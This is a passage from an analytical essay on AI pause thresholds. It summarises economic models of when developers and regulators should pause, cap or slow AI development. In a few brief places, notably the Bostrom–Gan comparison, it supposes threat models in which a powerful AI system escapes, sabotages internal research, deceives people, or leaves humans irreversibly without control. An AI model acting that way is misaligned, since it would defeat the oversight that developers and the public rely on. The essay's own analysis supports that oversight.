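The prospect of even a mediocre test lowers the threshold considerably. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing it now is worth 5 on average, and waiting for the test that catches half of dangerous models is worth 6.3. If the model passes, its chance of being dangerous falls to 5.3 percent. That would still be too high to release the model if another such test were coming, but if there is nothing more to learn, the threshold returns to 20 percent and the developer should release it.

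The acceptable risk has therefore risen from 4.3 to 20 percent, although the developer's preferences have not changed.

The threshold may stay constant for several periods and then jump. Suppose several tests are available, one per period, and each catches half of the dangerous models that the earlier ones missed. The threshold stays at 4.3 percent as long as at least one test remains, and jumps to 20 percent after the last. As in Wald's test, a constant threshold is right while the future looks the same at every step. If all the tests share a blind spot, only the first gives the developer any information, and the threshold jumps after that one.

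The loss from delay matters as much as the quality of the test. The threshold would be 0.25 percent if the wait for the truth were short enough that next period's payoffs counted 0.99 times as much as today's, and 7 percent if they counted only 0.7 times as much.

A rule based on this arithmetic would be easy to abuse, because the developer largely decides what it will learn. If it cancelled its remaining tests, it would have no further information to wait for, and its threshold would rise from 4.3 to 20 percent. A published rule would therefore have to count the information a developer could obtain at reasonable cost, whether or not it plans to obtain it.

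Waiting for information is also useless to someone who won't be able to act on it. Winter and Bullock make the corresponding case for governments in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep regulatory options open.

### Learning by waiting

In the example so far, information arrives because time passes. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at some unknown date, after which some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The harm is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more damage when people misuse it.

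Society learns whether a disaster is coming only by seeing years pass without one. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of striking each year, so each quiet year multiplies the odds that one is coming by e^(−λ). In one illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and the average wait for it is 20 years. The chance falls to 13 percent after 10 quiet years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

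The best policy lets the least dangerous sectors switch first and more dangerous ones follow as confidence grows. In the illustration, harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, the last sector should switch after about 40 years.

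If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the last sector should wait almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. Faster improvement makes a disaster more harmful, and puts so much of the technology's value in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. Although faster improvement delays the last sector's switch, their formula implies that the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18.

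A regulator could carry out this policy by taxing each sector's use of the new technology. The best tax falls as society becomes more confident and rises as the technology becomes more capable. With the starting figures above, growing confidence lowers the tax by 4 percent a year, while growing capability raises it by 2.6 or 3.8 percent. If capability grew faster than confidence, the tax should rise even if nothing had gone wrong. So a developer that wants to relax a threshold because its earlier models caused no disaster also has to show that its next model could not do much more damage than those models could.

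Until a disaster happens, anyone can calculate in advance how beliefs and capabilities will change in this model. The regulator could therefore publish the whole timetable as a scheduled threshold, with an emergency clause for a disaster. This works only because society in the model learns at the same rate whatever it does. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn about the risks from early use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

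### Learning by doing

Some dangers may appear only when people build or use a system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who believes the only appropriate way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn".

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines when that argument works. In its two-period model, harm shows up only through use. If an AI model is dangerous, releasing it to a share x of the population reveals the danger with probability x.

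The earlier numbers fit his model if the payoff of +10 or −40 arrives in each of the two periods. Suppose first that the developer can withdraw the AI model after release. A full release is worth 10 − 50p in the first period. It also reveals whether the AI model is safe, and the developer keeps it in the second period only if it is, which adds 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p). The total is positive when p is below 32 percent. The threshold without learning was 20 percent, so the prospect of learning raises the acceptable risk in this case.

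If the developer can't withdraw the model from people who already have it, the best first step may be a partial release. With these numbers, the developer should release to everyone when p is below about 12 percent, to some people when p is between 12 and about 23 percent, and to nobody above that. At 20 percent, releasing to half the population is best, with an expected value of 1.8, whereas releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody are both worth zero. If the model is dangerous, the half release has a 50 percent chance of revealing it while the other half of the population is still protected.

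Gans compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives without any release. The table shows how each affects the first release, relative to having no way to learn.

| Situation | Danger shows only in use | Danger can show in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can reverse the release | Release more | No effect |
| Release is irreversible and looks worthwhile | Release less | Release less |
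| Release is irreversible and looks too risky | Release some, if the risk is not too high | No effect |

The case for a stricter threshold while waiting for more information is strongest when the release is irreversible and the developer can get that information without releasing the model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse harm already done, such as a pandemic that someone used the model to start.

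Gans argues that laboratory evidence is most useful when a system behaves much the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as many physical products do. It is less useful when the danger depends on how people respond, as with social media. By that standard, a developer learns more from testing whether a model can break into a network than from testing how it might change an election.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a compromise, in which the developer first tests a model on a limited number of users. Their formula for the chance of learning something is

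(number of users ÷ number needed for certainty)^α,

where α is less than 1, so the first users teach the most. If α is one half, a hundredth of the full sample gives a 10 percent chance of an answer, and a quarter of it gives a 50 percent chance.

When the risk is high enough to require testing, a developer in this model tests on at least as many people as society would want, and usually more, because it ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic about the risks. Making developers pay for the damage they cause doesn't fully solve the problem, because an optimist expects to pay little. A tax based on expected harm would have to correct for each developer's private beliefs, which developers would have a reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator first choose between full release and a limited test, then decide after a test whether the developer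 may release the AI model widely or must withdraw it.

They point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, as an example of such testing. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group. Developers can learn a great deal from these releases about what a model can do, but the selected partners are not the people most likely to misuse it, so a trial without problems is weak evidence about what attackers would do.

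### A cap for a regulator who knows less than the developer

A developer usually learns about its technology before a regulator does, and the regulator may not know what kind of evidence the developer will find. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that does best in the worst case across all the ways the developer might learn.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer gradually raises the technology's level, such as the computing power used to train an AI system, learns privately along the way, and decides when to stop. Nobody can reverse the development. For any given belief about the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the benefit. The regulator chooses how much the developer must pay depending on where it stops.

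A simple rule provably gives the best possible guarantee. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more as it advances, and may not go beyond a hard cap. The cap is the level that maximises the combined expected payoff of developer and regulator, given what they believe at the start. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going up to the cap without learning anything on the way.

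The proof starts with the case where the developer learns nothing. In that case, no rule can give the regulator more than the largest combined payoff, because the developer won't pay more than it expects to gain. The fee and cap give the regulator exactly that maximum. The remaining step is to show that private learning can't make the regulator worse off.

- If the developer learns something alarming and stops below the cap, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too, since the developer is the keener of the two. This works because there is no charge for each further step. With such a charge, the developer might stop to save money when going on would be better for everyone.
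- If the developer learns something reassuring, it continues to the cap and stops there. The regulator loses nothing compared with the case where the developer learned nothing.

The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 40 for society but only 10 for its developer, and a safe one would bring each a gain of 10. Society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 20 percent, but the developer will go ahead at anything below 50 percent. If private tests lower the developer's estimate from 60 to 40 percent, it will continue in good faith. The regulator can infer from this decision that the test results were encouraging, but not that they brought the estimate below 20 percent.

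Without a cap, the worst case for the regulator is a continued lack of bad news that keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. In one of the paper's examples, where the public is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer, the possible loss grows without limit as development goes on. A constant tax on each step doesn't prevent this, but a tax that rises steeply enough can.

A fixed cap stops the developer even if it has found overwhelming evidence of safety. Inviting the developer to report its findings doesn't improve the guarantee, because the regulator has to allow for the possibility that there is nothing to report.

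If the regulator also learns, the best guarantee comes from a cap that follows the regulator's own beliefs, not the developer's private confidence. The cap rises if the regulator becomes more confident and can stop development early if the regulator becomes more worried. This supports moving a pause threshold when independent testers or regulators have seen the evidence for themselves, but not when the developer only says that it has become more confident.

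### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. Information may arrive because the developer scales up the technology or because time passes, and neither can always replace the other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after prolonged use, however many people use the system.

The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. This sets a maximum level of development for each period, based on what the regulator has learned by then. The developer may go up to that level without paying anything, but no further. The limit can stop rising but can't fall, because the model assumes that nobody can undo development.

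The partial release in the previous example is a simple example of such a limit. With a 20 percent chance of danger, the regulator allows a release to half the population in the first period. In the second period, it allows a release to everyone if no danger has appeared, and no further release if it has. Without this limit, a developer that bears only 10 of the 40 in harm would release to everyone immediately.

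Their first theorem is that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns and whatever its preferences, as long as it is more inclined to take risks than society. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator, so the result under direct control is the most any rule can guarantee. The harder part of the proof is showing that society is at least as well off whenever a better-informed developer chooses to go slower than the limit. The developer might do so because it has already learned bad news, or to keep the level low in case bad news comes later. Society has more to lose from a harmful technology, so it values that caution at least as much as the developer does.

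The second theorem is that this is the only rule with the best guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule for the remaining periods would clearly be better. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start, such as one that charges the developer less as it gets closer to the limit. But that discount encourages the developer to continue when it might otherwise have stopped, so the regulator would do better to remove it once development was under way.

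The speed limit is an evidence-driven threshold, so the theorem does not justify a developer raising its own threshold just because it has reached it.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

Both papers divide technologies into beneficial and harmful ones, but a frontier model may be safe in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity, or safe at one scale and dangerous at the next. This matters less for the first paper, because Koh and Sanguanmoo extend its results about fixed and adaptive caps to any number of possible states. The extension requires that the regulator's and the developer's payoffs each rise to a single peak and then fall, and that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator. The second condition could fail if, for example, a developer abandoned a model that would mainly help other people find vaccines. Stopping below the cap would then no longer be a sign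 that stopping was best for society.

The regulator in these models wants what is best for society and can observe how far the technology has advanced. A company that sets its own threshold may be able to observe this too, but it doesn't share the regulator's goal. If the developer is also the regulator, the cap is the level the developer prefers, and the public loses its guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

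The regulator also needs sensible beliefs, and it may learn less from experience than it seems to. In 2023 a public letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that this was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The stronger reason is what researchers learned by building and studying the models. Three years without significant harm are weak evidence about a rare disaster. With the figures that Acemoglu and Lensman use, they would lower a 20 percent chance only to about 18 percent.

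Neither paper's main model lets the payments depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful. In another paper, Gans finds that in many situations, making developers liable for harm after the event works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability alone isn't enough for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. In an extension where the harm a developer ignores grows with the square of the technology's level, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that liability aligns the developer's interests with society's only up to a certain level. Quadrupling the amount the developer can pay only doubles that level. Beyond that level, they still recommend a cap.

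Finally, both models include only one developer, so limiting that developer limits the technology. If a rival continues, the technology advances during the pause, and the option to stop it may be lost anyway. The pausing developer may still learn something from the rival's models, but it no longer controls how much danger the world accepts to gain that knowledge.

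## How the time remaining should shift the threshold

A developer with rivals can pause for only a limited time in total. How strict its threshold should be today therefore depends on how many more chances to pause it will have, and on whether a month of pausing would improve safety more now or later.

### Three clocks

People who say that time is short may be talking about different clocks.

- **Time until a dangerous capability arrives.** The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives its team's median dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering. They range from 2027 to 2030.
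- **Time until a rival catches up, or the lead.** The same forecasters put the United States four to eight months ahead of China. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.
- **The total length of pause that the developer can afford.** The lead usually limits this, but money or political support may run out sooner. An agreement between countries could extend it to years.

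The length of a pause also differs from how long it delays capabilities. Anthropic has postponed its pretraining run by about six weeks, while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept doing this, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

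### Rationing a single pause

Suppose a developer can pause once, at one of five checkpoints, such as five planned training runs. At each checkpoint it learns how much good a pause would do there, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It must then pause or move on, and it can't return to an earlier checkpoint. Mathematicians call this the Cayley–Moser problem. *Optimal Stopping*, a set of lecture slides, gives buying a house and looking for a job as examples.

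The solution works backwards, as it did for a test with a deadline. At the fifth checkpoint any pause is better than none, so the cut-off is 0 and the pause is worth 0.5 on average. At the fourth, the developer should pause only if the value is above 0.5. That happens half the time, with an average value of 0.75, and otherwise the developer moves on and expects 0.5. Reaching the fourth checkpoint is therefore worth 0.625, which becomes the cut-off at the third. In general, if E is the expected value of the checkpoints still to come, adding one more in front of them raises it to

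½ × (1 + E²),

a formula that *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) credits to Moser's work in 1956. The five cut-offs are 0.74, 0.70, 0.63, 0.50 and 0. With twenty more checkpoints to come, the cut-off would be about 0.92, according to bounds in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026).

The cut-off is the minimum benefit that would justify a pause. As the chances to pause run out, the cut-off falls and the developer should pause for a smaller benefit, so its pause threshold becomes stricter.

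Moving the cut-off adds little, though. The best moving rule averages 0.775. A developer that used a constant cut-off of 0.67 at the first four checkpoints, and always paused at the fifth if it still could, would average 0.767. The best constant cut-off for all five checkpoints averages 0.738, and most of the gap between it and the best moving rule arises because the developer sometimes finishes without having paused.

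The number of pauses available matters more. Having two pauses instead of one lowers the cut-off at the first checkpoint from 0.74 to 0.58. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) similarly proves that, in a related problem, someone who can make more selections should start making them earlier.

In practice, nobody knows how many checkpoints remain. Suppose each one has a 20 percent chance of being the last, and an unused pause is worth nothing. The developer still expects five checkpoints on average, but the chance of getting more is the same at each one, so the best cut-off stays constant at 0.50. This is well below the 0.74 that applies when the developer knows that four more checkpoints will follow.

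### When pauses gain or lose value over time

The example assumes that a pause is likely to do as much good at one checkpoint as at another. But a late pause might prevent more harm if danger grows with capability, and an early pause would do more good if safety research protects every later model, since early research then has more models to protect.

Suppose that the most a pause can achieve rises steadily from 0.2 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the fifth, or falls from 1 to 0.2. The cut-offs become:

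| Checkpoint | Same range throughout | Late pauses can achieve more | Early pauses can achieve more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | Never pause | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Never pause | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of pausing at the first checkpoint is 26 percent if the range of what a pause can achieve stays the same, zero if later pauses can achieve more, and 53 percent if earlier pauses can achieve more. So to decide how strict the threshold should be now, the developer needs to know how the value of a pause changes as models improve, as well as how many chances to pause are left.

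### State hazard and step hazard

That value depends partly on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources. State hazard is the danger of keeping an existing model, and it builds up for as long as people keep it. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how long the advance takes.

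Suppose a developer passes through ten levels of capability and spends a month at each. State hazard is 0.01 a month and step hazard is 0.02 per level. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).

- At one month per level, the total is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, a probability of 26 percent.
- At two months per level, the total is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, a probability of 33 percent.

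Going slower has made catastrophe more likely because it doubled the state hazard without changing the step hazard. The slower path is safer only if the extra ten months of safety research remove more than a quarter of the total hazard. Similarly, a complete pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues, so it matters how dangerous the existing model is when the pause begins.

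### Bostrom on when to pause

Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, given that waiting also has downsides, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people alive today. In his basic model, they have 40 years left to live on average, a successful launch would raise that to 1,400 years through better medicine, and a failed launch would kill everyone. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever the risk of failure is below 97 percent.

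The line becomes much stricter once people can wait for the risk to fall. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives

highest acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait, if risk starts at 20% |
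|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 5% | 32% | None |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

The acceptable risk is lowest when safety is improving fastest, because waiting achieves the most then. It rises when safety progress slows, so a developer that neglected safety research could use this formula to justify a looser threshold, much as it could by cancelling its remaining tests.

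Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. In phase 1, developers do not yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI) and can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when they have AGI but have not deployed it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, since researchers can test the AGI itself and use it to speed up their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps a year after that, slower for several more years and then minimal.

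A pause is therefore most valuable early in Phase 2. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years, and hurrying through Phase 1 can even be worthwhile to reach the windfall sooner.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails such a test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so the threshold depends on evidence rather than a fixed date. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

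The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. The paper's high tolerances for risk do depend heavily on whose interests count. In his forum post of the paper, Bostrom stresses that he set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, along with other factors that matter for choosing the best date.

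Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes humanity's point of view instead, and weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of waiting. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the background risk of extinction replaces the death rate. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety improving by 20 percent a year, this lowers the acceptable launch risk from 9.8 percent to about 0.4 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the wait grows from 3 years to 17. Counting future people therefore makes the threshold far stricter, but a pause still does the most good when researchers are learning fastest.

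### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard in any month, and a deadline for each capability milestone, so that a rival can't overtake. The regulator must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard of every later model:

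hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S).

The ceiling is a fixed risk threshold, but the capability it allows rises as the lab learns more about safety.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, development from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. There is room for a year of delay. Gan sets the ceiling for the hazard at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard passes this ceiling in month 13 and reaches 1.2 by the end of the 18 months. If it stayed at 1.2 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

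Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. Gan's best guess is that each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. That comes to 17.2 months, and the lab has 30 (the original 18 plus the year of delay). If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan guesses, the lab can't keep both promises on any schedule.

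A lab that promises to respect a fixed ceiling is therefore agreeing to pause for an unknown length of time. In one simulation, the lab slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. It finishes 12 months late if research is as productive as Gan guesses, 25 months late if research is half as productive, and 52 months late if a quarter as productive.

The ceiling by itself also allows a high total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Keeping the total risk below 10 percent would require an average hazard of no more than about 0.35 percent a month over 30 months, or 0.88 percent a month over 12.

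### Learn first, then replay

Under Gan's policy for keeping both promises, the lab holds capability constant for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

This works because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. It can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety. If only state hazard matters and safety knowledge keeps its value, this policy requires research to be only 3 percent more productive than the minimum any policy requires. If step hazard also counts, the gap is 21 percent, and the required productivity is 0.69 times Gan's best guess.

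At that productivity bound, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The comparison is conservative because the 75 percent figure is based on Gan's guess about how productive research is. Under the policy, customers also lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. They get nothing for the first two and a half years, which few companies could survive without outside support.

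Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the services lost to the promise. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below Gan's best guess, the lab could learn for seven and a half months and keep serving customers during the replay. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent of five-year services, with the chance of catastrophe still at 8 percent.

All of these figures rest on forecasters' judgments, as Gan says. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent as an example, along with an estimate that strict risk limits could reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause would produce that fall. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Scaling the danger and the ceiling down together doesn't change the research productivity required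 for the promises. However, the same policy loses more in a slower scenario, giving up 43 percent of five-year services if full-speed development takes 36 months.

Gan also assumes that the lab follows the rule and that pausing doesn't affect the growth of computing power.

### When a later pause is better

For a lab that pauses and then resumes the same path, Gan derives the value of a short pause per month as

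m × A − w,

where m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the lab advances, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep. After month 15.9 it is negative, so pausing then makes catastrophe more likely.

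Waiting to pause could be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because what researchers learn early may lose its value as models change. Waiting is better when the extra protection after the later pause outweighs both the protection lost before it and any extra danger during that pause. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves capability research into safety.

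| Safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the lab pauses at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

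The AI Futures Project argues that time late in this period is much more valuable, partly because smarter AIs can help with safety. In Gan's scenario, that justifies waiting only if early knowledge also fades, and even then the later pause lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

A ceiling may also rule out the best date. In the last row of the table, which uses a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the lab must start its pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, a year of research doesn't protect the final models well enough, and if it starts later, it has already exceeded the ceiling. Under the original ceiling of 0.049, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

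Bostrom and Gan give different advice partly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous a system is before deployment. In Bostrom's main models, a finished AGI is harmless until it is deployed, so developers can study it safely while they wait. Gan treats the most capable systems as very dangerous even before deployment. If a powerful system can escape or sabotage research inside the company, the safest time to pause is before developers build it.

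A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress, because the lab resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous later levels. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and so does a permanent cut in capability research. The early pause loses its benefit if rushing makes each step more dangerous, which is why Bostrom lists a stockpile of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

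### Short timelines and scarce delay

If dangerous capabilities are close, few checkpoints remain, so a developer should set a lower threshold for pausing than it would if many remained. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. An early pause would give the United States time to negotiate and show that it is serious. If the pause led to an agreement, it would increase the total delay available rather than use it up.

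The opposing argument is that an early pause uses up delay that would be more useful later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Bostrom adds that people who decide an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would have helped.

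That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research and believes another year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he still rejected stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, but wanted to slow it down during what he called its "most treacherous stretch".

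The AI Futures Project's team was confident in August that aggressive slowing should begin by roughly when the Automated Coder arrives, but disagreed about whether to begin immediately. A developer that plans to wait may never pause, because governments may change their minds, or because more dangerous milestones may pass before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. Starting early might shrink the lead over China, or might preserve that lead if companies used the time to stop China from stealing their models.

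The two sides would have to settle how much a month of pausing now would reduce the danger compared with a month at the Automated Coder, and how likely the later pause is to happen. As a rough calculation, suppose the developer can pause for only one month, and a month now would reduce the danger half as much as a month later. Pausing now is better if the later pause has less than a 50 percent chance of happening. If a month now would reduce the danger only a tenth as much, that chance would have to be below 10 percent. Short timelines strengthen the case for a strict threshold today mainly because they bring the benefits of the two pauses closer together and leave less time to make the later pause dependable.

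Developers can also improve those odds without giving up much of their lead. Everyone on the AI Futures Project's team supported trying moderate restrictions immediately, so that companies and regulators would know how to impose stronger ones later. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice.

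## How rivals affect the threshold

A rival limits how long a developer can pause, but it can also change how much risk the developer is willing to accept. Some companies' policies allow for this, with clauses that let them relax their requirements if others go ahead without comparable safeguards. The case for loosening a threshold in that situation has three premises:

- One developer's pause barely lowers the total risk.
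- The pause hands the lead to a less careful rival.
- A developer that pauses loses its influence over rivals and governments.

### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Suppose five developers each create an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9⁵, or 59.0 percent, so together they create a 41.0 percent chance. If one of them stops for good, the other four still create a 34.4 percent chance, so the marginal risk from each developer is only 6.6 percentage points.

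Each of the five developers can truthfully point this out and use the danger from the other four to excuse its own. If they all go ahead, the world faces the full 41 percent risk. Their marginal risks add up to only 33 points, so no developer counts the other 8.

A limit on marginal risk, the amount each developer adds to the total, also becomes easier to meet as the field gets more dangerous. If each developer independently carries a 10 percent risk, going from five developers to ten raises the total risk from 41 to 65 percent but lowers each developer's marginal risk from 6.6 to 3.9 points. A company that limited its marginal risk to 5 points would have to stop in the field of five but could continue in the field of ten. A limit on each developer's own risk avoids this problem. If all five developers kept their own risk to 2 percent, the total would be just under 10 percent.

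Describing 6.6 percentage points as "barely" is also debatable, because if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that amounts to more than 500 million expected deaths.

One developer's pause reduces risk less if developers share a flaw. Suppose five developers use the same safety method, there is a 10 percent chance that it doesn't work, and any one of them would then cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 10 percent, and it stays at 10 percent if one developer pauses. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that similar technology also makes companies more likely to race to deploy too early.

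Even a small reduction in risk is a reason to pause, so a developer that wants to continue has to show that pausing has a downside. Such developers usually argue that someone worse would take the lead if they paused.

### Whether a pause hands over the lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". How much this matters depends on how much more dangerous the rival is and how much the pause improves its chances.

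Suppose whoever finishes first determines the outcome, and the leader has a 70 percent chance of finishing first. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the leader finishes first and 20 percent if the rival does, so the total risk is 13 percent. If a pause would cut the leader's risk to 4 percent, it would lower the total risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first rose from 30 percent to no more than about 56 percent. If the rival's risk were 40 percent, that limit would be about 42 percent. If the rival's risk were 10 percent, the same as the leader's before the pause, pausing would lower the total risk unless the rival became certain to finish first.

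A rival's chances of catching up during a pause depend partly on whether it can progress without the leader. Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that others copy AI knowledge so quickly that racing ahead often helps competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by copying. It starts six months behind, and copying supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. When the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would take 4.4 months.

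Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, so the model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 80 percent. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months at the start and while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent if both pause.

A fixed monthly risk ceiling that only the leader obeys does much worse. When Gan ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent, but when the follower races, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous models and fewer precautions. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

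The premise about the lead can therefore hold for a late pause but not an early one. It also doesn't justify dropping safeguards that cause little delay.

### Influence and what a pause signals

A company at the frontier can show that safeguards are practical, and governments have reason to listen to it. It may lose some of that influence if it falls far behind, but a pause can also influence others.

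*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), one result is that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A company that promises to relax its threshold whenever its rivals do offers them less restraint in exchange for theirs.

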